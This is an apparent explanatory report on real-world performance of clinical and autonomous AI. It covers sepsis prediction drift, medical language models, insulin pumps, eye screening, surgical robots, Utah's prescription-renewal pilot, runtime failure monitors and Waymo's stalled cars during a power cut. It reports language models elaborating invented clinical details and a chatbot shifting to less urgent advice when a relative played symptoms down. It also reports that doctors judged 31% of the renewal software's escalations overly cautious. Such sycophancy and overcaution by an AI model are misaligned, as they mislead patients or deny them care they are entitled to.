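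A test at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts and New Hampshire supports this explanation. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version on 198,494 visits without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 across all visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In 68% of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis.

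The AUROC also depended on how sepsis was defined. For the same patients and predictions, it was 0.94 under the definition that US authorities use for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance. The number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. Hospitals that define sepsis differently may therefore publish different AUROCs for equally good models.

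False alarms remain a heavy burden. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alarms to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours reduces the number of alarms but doesn't make any single alarm more accurate.

A model with a moderate AUROC can still help patients if staff respond well to its warnings. Epic's Deterioration Index, which scores the risk that a patient is getting worse, had an average AUROC of 0.79 across external tests. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, the highest scores automatically alert a rapid response team. After 11 hospitals introduced this system, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*. Other improvements in care could account for some of the fall, because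 the comparison is between different periods.

### How performance changes after deployment

A model that passes its local test may not stay accurate. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, with no changes to the models or their alarm thresholds. The study measured AUROC and also calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the frequency of the outcome. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them will have the outcome.

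One way to measure calibration is to fit a line:

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × predicted log-odds

A well-calibrated model has an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

| Model | AUROC: before, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: before, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
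| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk from CT and MRI scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

Model A's intercept also fell, to −0.36. If that intercept and the slope of 0.71 belong to the same calibration line, about 65% of the patients given an 80% risk deteriorated, as did about 4% of those given a 2% risk. The AUROC cannot detect this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. The alarm is triggered when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, so the number of patients above the threshold can drift while the AUROC stays high.

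Kopanitsa concludes that calibration worsens before ranking ability does. This fits models A and B well but model D poorly, because model D's AUROC dropped by 0.03 within six months, while the change in its calibration slope was still within the margin of error.

Loss of calibration was much more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. In models A and B, the growing gaps were in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. This association is useful because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately, whereas the outcomes took from a day to eight weeks to arrive. But the study covers only four anonymous models in one organisation, and it doesn't prove that the gaps caused the errors.

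Performance does not always decline like this. Dutta and colleagues checked the AUROC every week for five and a half months and found no drift. Their study period was shorter, though, and clinicians could not see the scores, so they could not react to them.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for ways to detect a shift in the data before patients' outcomes are known. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020 to build a model that predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. A detector then compared the distribution of the model's outputs for recent patients with that for the original patients, and reported a shift if the two differed by more than chance would explain.

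The detector found shifts for younger patients, for patients from nursing homes and for changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. The changes in ordering lowered the AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and the BNP change lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test.

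The researchers found a shift from Covid-19 in April 2020, but not when they pooled data from the whole pandemic period. A detector that averages over too long a period can therefore miss a short, severe change.

In one study, models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones. A plausible reason is that academic hospitals see a wider range of illness, though the study did not establish this.

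### Language models and altered cases

Doctors now also consult general-purpose language models, which score very well on medical exams. Researchers have tested whether the models still score as well after small changes to the questions.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues took 68 multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers", leaving the clinical content unchanged. Six models lost between 9 and 38 percentage points of accuracy, and the two trained to reason at length lost the least. The drop suggests that the models had partly relied on recognising a familiar answer, although the altered questions are also harder because they require ruling out every other option.

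Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short cases that each contained one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. Six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. Instructing the models to use only verified information lowered the average from 66% to 44%. Models could also repeat or elaborate on a mistaken entry in a real patient's notes.

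In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, a team at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for the public. When a friend or relative in a borderline case played down the symptoms, the chatbot often changed its advice, mostly towards less urgent care. A human doctor might be swayed too. The models in all three studies are older than today's best, which may well do better. Written cases also leave out the examination and follow-up that would correct some errors on a ward.

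### When local adjustment helps and when it hurts

Developers commonly reply that a hospital should adjust the model to its own patients. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that Epic gave this answer after a review of 22 studies found an average AUROC of 0.65 for its sepsis model. Epic also said that most of those studies covered first-generation models, and the later results at four health systems largely support its response.

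The simplest adjustment is recalibration, which changes the predicted risks but not the order of the patients. If only the prevalence has changed, from π₁ to π₂, the correction is exact:

new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

When prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, recalibration divides the predicted odds by 11, so a predicted risk of 50% becomes about 8%. This corrects the risk the doctor sees, but the model is no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones, and at the same sensitivity it raises just as many false alarms. Recalibration also can't restore a missing blood count or make the pneumonia model base its predictions on the lungs.

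It also needs enough local cases. A common rule of thumb is at least 100, which at 1% prevalence means 10,000 patients. At the rate in the New York children's study, reaching 100 cases would take about 88,000 emergency visits.

Retraining can improve the ranking as well, but Subasri and colleagues found several ways it can go wrong. The more community-hospital data a model was trained on, the worse it did at academic hospitals. Tuning by hospital type helped at six of the seven sites, but at the other, leaving one particular hospital out of the training data worked best. Training for too long on recent patients made the model lose what it had learned from earlier ones.

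Updating the model when the detector flagged a shift worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule, and better than leaving it unchanged during the pandemic. The article reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model. A gain that large is hard to believe, because the old model would have had to perform close to chance and the updated one almost perfectly, but the finding that updating helped is more credible.

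The Toronto tests used past records, so no clinician had acted on the predictions. In live use, care prompted by a model's warnings can distort the data later used to update it. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, which is above the 30% alarm threshold, and prompt care prevents half of the 40 expected cases. The records then show 20 cases, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates the model on these records, the predicted risk for similar patients will fall to 20%. They will no longer trigger the alarm or get the extra care, and about 40 in every 100 will deteriorate.

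Model A in Kopanitsa's study sent high-risk patients' names to the ward team, so some of its apparent loss of calibration could in principle have occurred because extra care prevented the outcomes it predicted. A hospital can distinguish this effect from a real loss of calibration only if it records who received extra care because of an alarm, or withholds some alarms at random, which is hard to justify once staff believe that the alarms save lives. Few hospitals have settled procedures for this. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommended monitoring after deployment. However, the reviews showed little agreement on how large a change should trigger a correction, and they contained little evidence from models in routine use.

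## What happens when a medical system acts without a clinician?

A few medical systems set drug doses, report screening results, cut tissue or renew prescriptions on their own. Developers try to keep this safe by making the task narrow and having the system pass unusual cases to a person. That works only if the system can detect unusual cases and someone is available to take them.

### Insulin pumps that set the dose

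People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood. An automated pump supplies it, guided by a glucose sensor under the skin.

Control-IQ, from the US pump maker Tandem, predicts the user's glucose 30 minutes ahead. If the prediction is below 70 mg/dL, it stops the insulin. Above 160, it raises the background flow, and above 180 it can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour. Leaving aside insulin that is still working from earlier doses, the size of the extra dose is:

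Dose = 0.6 × (predicted glucose − 110) / *F*

*F* is how far one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose. Suppose *F* is 50, and the user eats 60 grams of carbohydrate without telling the pump. At one unit per 10 grams, the meal needs 6 units. When predicted glucose reaches 230, the software gives 1.4 units and then has to wait an hour. Injected insulin also takes about an hour to reach its full effect, so the user's glucose will stay high for some time. This is why most systems still ask users to announce meals.

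Exercise can instead make glucose fall too low, because working muscles use it up and a pump can stop giving insulin but can't remove what it has already given. Users therefore have to tell the software about exercise too, ideally well beforehand, so that it aims for a higher glucose level.

In a six-month trial of the automated insulin system Control-IQ with 168 people (Brown et al., 2019), the share of time that users' glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71%. It stayed at 59% for people with a sensor and an ordinary pump. One person on the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin, after the insulin tubing failed. A blocked tube and an infection can both raise glucose. More insulin is the right response to a rise caused by infection, but it can't get through a blocked tube.

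The bionic pancreas, a more automated design, needs only the user's weight to start, and users describe each meal as usual-sized, larger or smaller. In a 13-week trial with 326 people, published in 2022, it lowered average glucose more than usual care did. Severe low-glucose events were more frequent with the device, at 17.7 per 100 person-years compared with 10.8 under usual care, but those rates come from only about 13 events, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

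Sensor errors are harder to handle because the software has no other measurement of the user's glucose. In November 2025, the sensor maker Abbott warned that about three million of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors in the United States might read falsely low for long periods. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide possibly linked to the problem. Those figures include people who dose by hand, but an automated pump receiving falsely low readings would also hold back insulin while the user's glucose climbed. If the sensor signal disappears, a typical pump returns to a preset background rate, but this fallback doesn't help when the sensor keeps sending wrong readings that look plausible.

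### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018, was the first autonomous diagnostic AI. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* uses "autonomous" to mean that no physician reviews the images at the point of care. Clinic staff photograph the retina, and the software reports whether the patient should see a specialist, who still makes the final diagnosis.

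In the main trial of 900 patients, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. It could read the images of about 96% of patients. A rival system, EyeArt, had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% in its own trial, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*.

Medical systems can have much more trouble in ordinary clinics, as Google's early experience in Thailand showed. In a 2020 study of 11 clinics, Beede and colleagues found that Google's system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images nurses submitted in the first six months. Many clinics had no room they could darken for photography. Google had set a strict standard for image quality to avoid wrong results, so some patients with no sign of disease had to travel to a specialist because their picture was blurred.

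A more recent test at a health centre in Moga, India, found the opposite problem. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, the software accepted 682 of 686 eyes, including 46 of the 50 that human graders judged unreadable. Cataracts clouded 21 of those 50, and the software issued a result for all 21, though nobody can tell from the photographs whether those results were right.

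The software also missed disease in the eyes that people could read, catching 78.9% of cases that needed referral and only 26.5% of cases of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The study reports a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for retinopathy of any severity, but these seem to have been swapped. The software flagged 124 eyes and the graders flagged 189, so its sensitivity was at most 66%.

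Sensitivity also depends on which classification defines a referable case. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a test of IDx-DR in a Dutch diabetes programme. In the same patients, the same software caught 91% of referable cases under one standard classification and 68% under another.

Evidence for these tools is also weaker when a study includes few sick patients. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, a tool called DAIRET caught every referable case among 1,051 patients, but there were only 25 such cases, and none was severe. A tool that misses one case in ten would still catch all 25 about 7% of the time.

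### Robots that carry out part of an operation

Surgeons control nearly all surgical robots by hand. The best-known exception is SRT-H, which carries out the clipping and cutting steps of a gallbladder removal. Its developers trained it on 17 hours of captioned video (heise online, *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*). One model gives an instruction in words, either the next step or a correction such as moving an arm to the left, and a second model turns it into movement. An earlier robot from the same group needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan (Cosmos, *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*).

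Kim, Chen and Hansen report in *SRT-H* that the robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders they tried, without human intervention. It made mistakes, but the planner detected them and issued corrections. The researchers also varied the robot's starting position and used dye to change the tissue's appearance.

Axel Krieger, who led the work, compared the robot to a vehicle that can "navigate any road, in any condition", GDN Online reports. Success on eight gallbladders can't support that comparison, because a robot that succeeds 70% of the time would complete eight in a row about once in 17 tries. The organs had also been removed from pigs, so they did not bleed or move with breathing.

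In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a two-armed robot removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits. It worked under shared autonomy, with a person still involved in the control, so this isn't evidence that the robot could have operated alone. The researchers trained it from scratch on 849 demonstrations recorded in living animals. Training it first on removed organs did not change any of its decisions in live animals. If that holds more widely, practice on removed organs is a poor way to prepare a robot for living patients, and success on them may be a poor predictor of how it will perform in patients.

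### Automated prescription renewal in Utah

In January 2026, the US state of Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. State and federal laws don't allow this, but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how software can renew a prescription. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new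 drug or change a dose, and the list of 192 permitted drugs excludes controlled substances. The case goes to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is clinically complex or the patient requests it.

Under the agreement, doctors would check the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached a pharmacy, review those of the next 1,000 afterwards, and then sample 5–10% a month. But 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is an average of 1.3 per drug, so the software could have moved on to after-the-fact review with many drugs barely tested. The state has since tightened the rule to require 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of drugs, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

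Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They wanted more information on the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

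The 97% agreement rate is flattering because the second doctor reviewed only cases that the first had questioned, which could only raise the rate. Rechecking the approvals as well might have lowered it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, offer a fairer comparison, showing that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other.

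Other pilots have a stricter test. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of both thresholds if the two companies measure agreement the same way.

*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that after about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. A doctor still had to authorise every renewal at that point, so the record is reassuring about the software and doctors together but doesn't show what the software would do alone.

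### What the renewal software cannot find out

The reviewing doctors judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so their agreement can't show what the software missed. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses this problem. A full medical record may contain blood tests, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses, while Surescripts mainly shows which drugs a pharmacy supplied.

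A patient who has taken metformin for diabetes for years might not know that their kidneys have begun to fail, which can make the drug dangerous. They feel well, and nobody has told them. The bottle matches the prescription, the dispensing record is regular, and all the patient's answers are reassuring. Everything the software can check looks normal, so no escalation rule is triggered.

The office argues in its defence that much ordinary prescribing is no better informed. Pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from the dispensing history alone, and busy clinics often approve renewals after a brief look. The comparison is reasonable, though the memorandum concedes that a pharmacist or emergency doctor also sees the patient, and that past records matter most in long-term illness.

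The memorandum's other argument, that the permitted list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, is weaker. The list includes metformin, for which the memorandum itself names kidney tests as relevant. The memorandum also proposes requiring recent blood tests for several other listed drugs, including the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the agreement only after it was made, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state continued the pilot but removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from it. The office also recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records, but did not make this a condition of renewal.

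Utah has since gone beyond renewals, for a smaller set of drugs. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a company, Nolla Health, began offering first-time acne prescriptions there on 5 October 2026. The company's software scores a scan of the patient's face, then uses the score and the patient's medical history to choose among eight creams and gels. A doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand and for the next 400 afterwards. Choosing a treatment is harder than renewing one, but the likely side effects are redness and peeling, so a mistake would usually do much less harm than a wrong blood thinner.

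### Who takes the cases that the system refuses

These operating domains are narrow in different ways. Nolla's covers one condition and eight drugs, and SRT-H's covers part of one operation. An insulin pump handles one drug and one measurement, but it has to work during meals, fevers, sleep and sport. A screening tool can reject a blurred photograph and leave the patient no worse off that day, but a pump that stops giving insulin for long enough will make its user ill. The pump therefore has to fall back to a preset rate and alert the user, who may be asleep.

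In screening, refusals can create a lot of work. The table shows the results at the refusal rates from the IDx-DR trial and from Google's Thai clinics (where the 21% is a share of images, not patients). It assumes that 100 of 1,000 patients have eye disease, that unreadable images are spread evenly, and that the tool has IDx-DR's trial accuracy and refers everyone whose images it can't read.

| Share refused | Patients referred | Of those, patients with disease |
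|---|---|---|
| 4% | 204 | 88 |
| 21% | 345 | 90 |

At the higher refusal rate, the tool refers 141 more people to a specialist, and about two more are found to have disease. That number would be higher if, as with the cataracts in Moga, unreadable images came disproportionately from patients who needed an eye doctor anyway. These figures also assume that everyone referred sees the specialist. If half can't make the journey, referral helps only the other half.

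Even so, a system that declines many cases can reduce the total work. Doctronic's software declined 28% of renewals, but without it a clinic might have had to handle every case. In Spain, a retinal tool called NaIA-RD would have cut clinicians' workload to less than a quarter when used autonomously, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. The remaining cases are likely to be harder than average, though, so removing three quarters of a clinic's cases would probably save less than that share of its time.

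Refusals can also be unnecessary. Doctors judged 31% of Doctronic's clinical escalations overly cautious, and the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. Loosening the rules would spare some patients a wait, but the system would probably approve some renewals that a doctor should stop. Utah would need to repeat the review after such a change, because the results from the first five months come from the more cautious version.

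A patient who is refused a renewal may not reach a doctor. When Doctronic's software can't match a patient to a prescription, the agreement requires it to apologise and give an email address for technical support. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, according to one estimate in the state's memorandum, and the pilot is meant partly to help them. For someone taking clopidogrel to keep a heart stent open, running out of tablets while waiting for a reply could be more dangerous than an imperfectly checked renewal.

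## Can a system recognise an unfamiliar situation and get help?

Before a system can refuse an unusual case or ask for help, it has to detect that the case is unusual. The component that does this is called a runtime monitor. Most monitors give each input a score that should be higher for inputs unlike the training data, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection.

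### How a monitor scores an input

The cheapest score comes from the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a number *z* for each label it knows, then converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(label *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The unfamiliarity score is 1 minus the largest probability. It often misses strange inputs, because it is high only when the probability is spread over several labels. The formula divides all the probability among the classifier's labels, even when none of them fits, and one label can get nearly all of it. Suppose the labels are car, pedestrian and cyclist, and a loose horse produces the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The classifier labels the horse a cyclist with 98% confidence.

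Distance-based monitors use the inside of the network. Shortly before its output, a neural network has reduced an image to a list of numbers called features, and similar images tend to have similar features. The monitor stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training images' features, and measures how far the new image's features *f* are from them:

*D*² = (*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance, *D*, measures each deviation relative to the normal spread in that direction. If a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 gives a squared distance, *D*², of 9. With a standard deviation of 6, the same value would give a *D*² of only 1.

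The method assumes that the training features form roughly bell-shaped clusters, usually one per label, and that the features capture whatever is new. The second assumption can easily fail. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on video frames of gallbladder surgery, using a network trained to identify instruments. Monitors had trouble detecting light smoke, probably because encoding background smoke does little to help identify instruments.

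A third kind of score needs an ensemble, which is a set of models trained on the same task from different random starting points. If *M* models give the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_M that an object is a pedestrian, with mean *p̄*, their disagreement is:

*V* = (1/*M*) Σ (*p*ₘ − *p̄*)²

Two models that output 0.95 and 0.05 have the same mean as two models that both output 0.5, but a *V* of about 0.2 rather than zero. The second pair's input may simply show a blurred figure, whereas the first pair's disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. This interpretation assumes that models agree only where the data did determine the answer, which is false when they have learned the same shortcut, such as the metal marker on the X-rays.

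None of these scores comes with a threshold, but developers can use conformal prediction to set one. The developer takes *n* ordinary cases that were not in the training data, scores them and sorts the scores from low to high. The threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. With 99 cases and an α of 5%, it is the 95th score. A new ordinary case is equally likely to rank in any of the 100 places among the 99, so it has at most a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold.

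This works for any model and any score, but it assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the 99. It limits only false alarms, so a monitor that gave every input a random score would have the same guarantee but catch only about 5% of novel inputs. Most monitors that work from a robot's control model set their thresholds using only successful runs, according to *FailBench* (2026), a comparison of failure detectors. This means developers don't have to collect failures, but they don't learn how many failures the monitor would miss.

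### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Detecting novelty is only an indirect way to detect errors. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor: those that check whether the system is within its operating domain, those that compare inputs with the training data, and those that try to predict whether the model will get a given input wrong.

A novel input does no harm if the model can safely ignore what is new about it. When researchers recoloured the walls in a simulated robot's workspace, the robot's success rate hardly changed. A model can also fail on familiar inputs. Its training data may include thousands of pedestrians half hidden by parked vans, and it can still miss the next one because the visible half looks like a post.

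Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and that a model is wrong on 20% of novel inputs and 0.1% of familiar ones. Over a million inputs, it would make 200 errors on novel inputs and 999 on familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch only 17% of the errors, and the model would have handled 800 of the 1,000 flagged inputs correctly.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping a separate failure record for each situation inside the operating domain, such as rain at night. Each record includes an uncertainty, *u* = *W* / (*n* + *W*), where *n* is the number of observations and *W* is usually the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, success and failure, *u* is 20% after 8 observations and 1% after 198. A car could then be cautious in night rain if its perception often fails there, or if there is too little evidence to tell.

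### Why most alarms are false

Real monitors are far from perfect and novel inputs are rare, so most of their alarms can be false. Suppose again that 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and that a monitor catches 95% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 inputs it raises 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms are right, by the same arithmetic as for sepsis alarms. For half the alarms to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,000 familiar inputs.

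Researchers often work with much higher false-alarm rates. *EvoEye* (2026), a monitor tested on Baidu's open-source Apollo driving software, has thresholds meant to give rates of 1% and 5%. If a monitor with a 1% rate still caught 95% of novel inputs, about 9% of its alarms would be for novel inputs.

The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on how often the monitor checks. A monitor that checks ten camera frames a second and wrongly flags 5% of them raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several flagged frames in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors in different frames were independent, because successive frames are nearly identical and tend to cause the same mistake.

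When an alarm that is right 2% of the time goes off, an unfamiliar situation is still about 19 times as likely as it was before. That may be enough reason for a car to slow down a little, but not to call a person, who would get more than 50 false alarms for each true one and would soon expect the next to be false.

### Monitors on changes they were not tuned for

Developers usually tune a monitor on examples of novelty they already have. Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmark gives some idea of how monitors perform on other kinds. They tested 24 monitors on microscope images of tumours, frames of gallbladder surgery and MRI scans of the brain. They tuned the monitors only on "near" novelty, such as a different tumour type or different surgical instruments, but also tested them on "far" novelty, such as another organ or another kind of operation. The table gives the AUROC for telling novel images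 from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Monitor | Tumours: near, far | Surgery: near, far | Brain: near, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.50, 0.33 | 0.54, 0.78 |
| Distance, one late layer | 0.63, 0.91 | 0.76, 0.51 | 0.96, 1.00 |
| Distance and confidence combined (ViM) | 0.63, 0.85 | 0.81, 0.55 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| Distance, many layers | 0.92, 1.00 | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.99, 1.00 |

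Far novelty should be easier to detect than near novelty, and in the tumour and brain tests it was. In surgery, the combined monitor's score fell from 0.81 for near novelty to 0.55 for far novelty. The confidence monitor scored 0.33, which is worse than chance, because the network was usually more confident about bowel polyps and cataract operations than about the gallbladder surgery it was trained on. When it labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on ordinary frames and 94% on frames from robotic kidney surgery on pigs.

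Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the good scores of the monitor in the last row may be misleading. Its tuning used examples of novel images to decide how much weight to give each layer. It also draws on early layers, which respond to colours and edges, so it is especially good at detecting a different scanner or stain. It did much worse on images of a new tumour type from the same scanner and laboratory as the training images. A hospital that relied on it might therefore miss an unfamiliar disease, even if it got an alarm for every new machine.

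Monitors for robot arms have performed worse. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) used 434 recorded runs of real arms, controlled by four vision-language-action models, to study a monitor that predicts during a run whether the run will fail. The monitor's AUROC was 0.62 on the task it was built for, but 0.536, little better than chance, after a switch to another task or another version of the model. The test was severe, because the monitor had been trained on only ten runs and each switch also changed the network whose features it used, but companies do update their robots' software and give them new tasks.

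Jadhav and colleagues then let the monitor learn from the outcome of each run, by refitting only its last layer, and the AUROC after a switch rose to 0.656. Their alarm threshold τ also adapts, in simulation at least. After each successful run it changes by:

η × (*A* − α)

Here *A* is 1 if the monitor raised a false alarm and 0 if it didn't. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so the two balance when one successful run in ten sets off an alarm. This version of conformal prediction keeps the long-run rate of false alarms near the target even when conditions change, but it too gives no guarantee about how many failures the monitor catches. The learning also requires failures, which is much less tolerable when a failure means a car hitting someone than when it means a robot arm dropping a bowl.

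Such monitors can also get inflated scores by accident. In one set of simulated tasks, every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a monitor that only measured elapsed time would have flagged every failure and raised false alarms on about 10% of successes. Jadhav and colleagues therefore counted only the part of each run before the earliest recorded finish, and the timer's AUROC fell to exactly 0.5, which is chance level.

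No method scored best on all the simulated tests. Distance from earlier successful runs did best on one set of tasks, scoring 0.805 against 0.698 for the unchanged monitor, but did worse than the unchanged monitor on another set. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that scores for single inputs can also miss a failure that builds up from many small, related errors over a run. Its monitor, Sentinel, therefore checks whether successive actions are consistent and whether the robot is making progress on the task.

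Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested a standard failure monitor on a real robot arm facing clutter, new objects and new tasks. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. The monitor scored 0.41, while labelling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. Adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the monitor's training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54. With a second robot model, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. The monitor's scores are averages over nine thresholds, some very strict, so a well-chosen threshold could do better.

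There are few published figures on how well vehicles recognise unfamiliar situations. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that compares different perception models and flags unfamiliar scenes, but its evaluation is only qualitative and the measured road trials are still to come. The evidence from real crashes is discouraging, because Tesla's updated monitor would seldom have helped in glare and fog.

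### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, so they could handle dark signals.

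Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. The fallback failed at about 5 p.m., when requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

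The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. The city called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes, The Voice of San Francisco reports. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

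Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars. That can be plenty if cars need help independently of each other. For example, if each car needs an assistant 1% of the time, an average of 30 cars need one at any moment, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the number would almost never reach 70. But if a power cut raises the share to 10% for 829 cars in the same area, those cars need 83 assistants at once, the rest of the fleet needs another 22, and 35 cars have to wait.

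These shares are invented, because all seven companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to say how often their cars need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, outsiders cannot work out how large an emergency a company's staff could handle.

Cars waiting for help can also make the queue worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each car's request separately can't coordinate that order.

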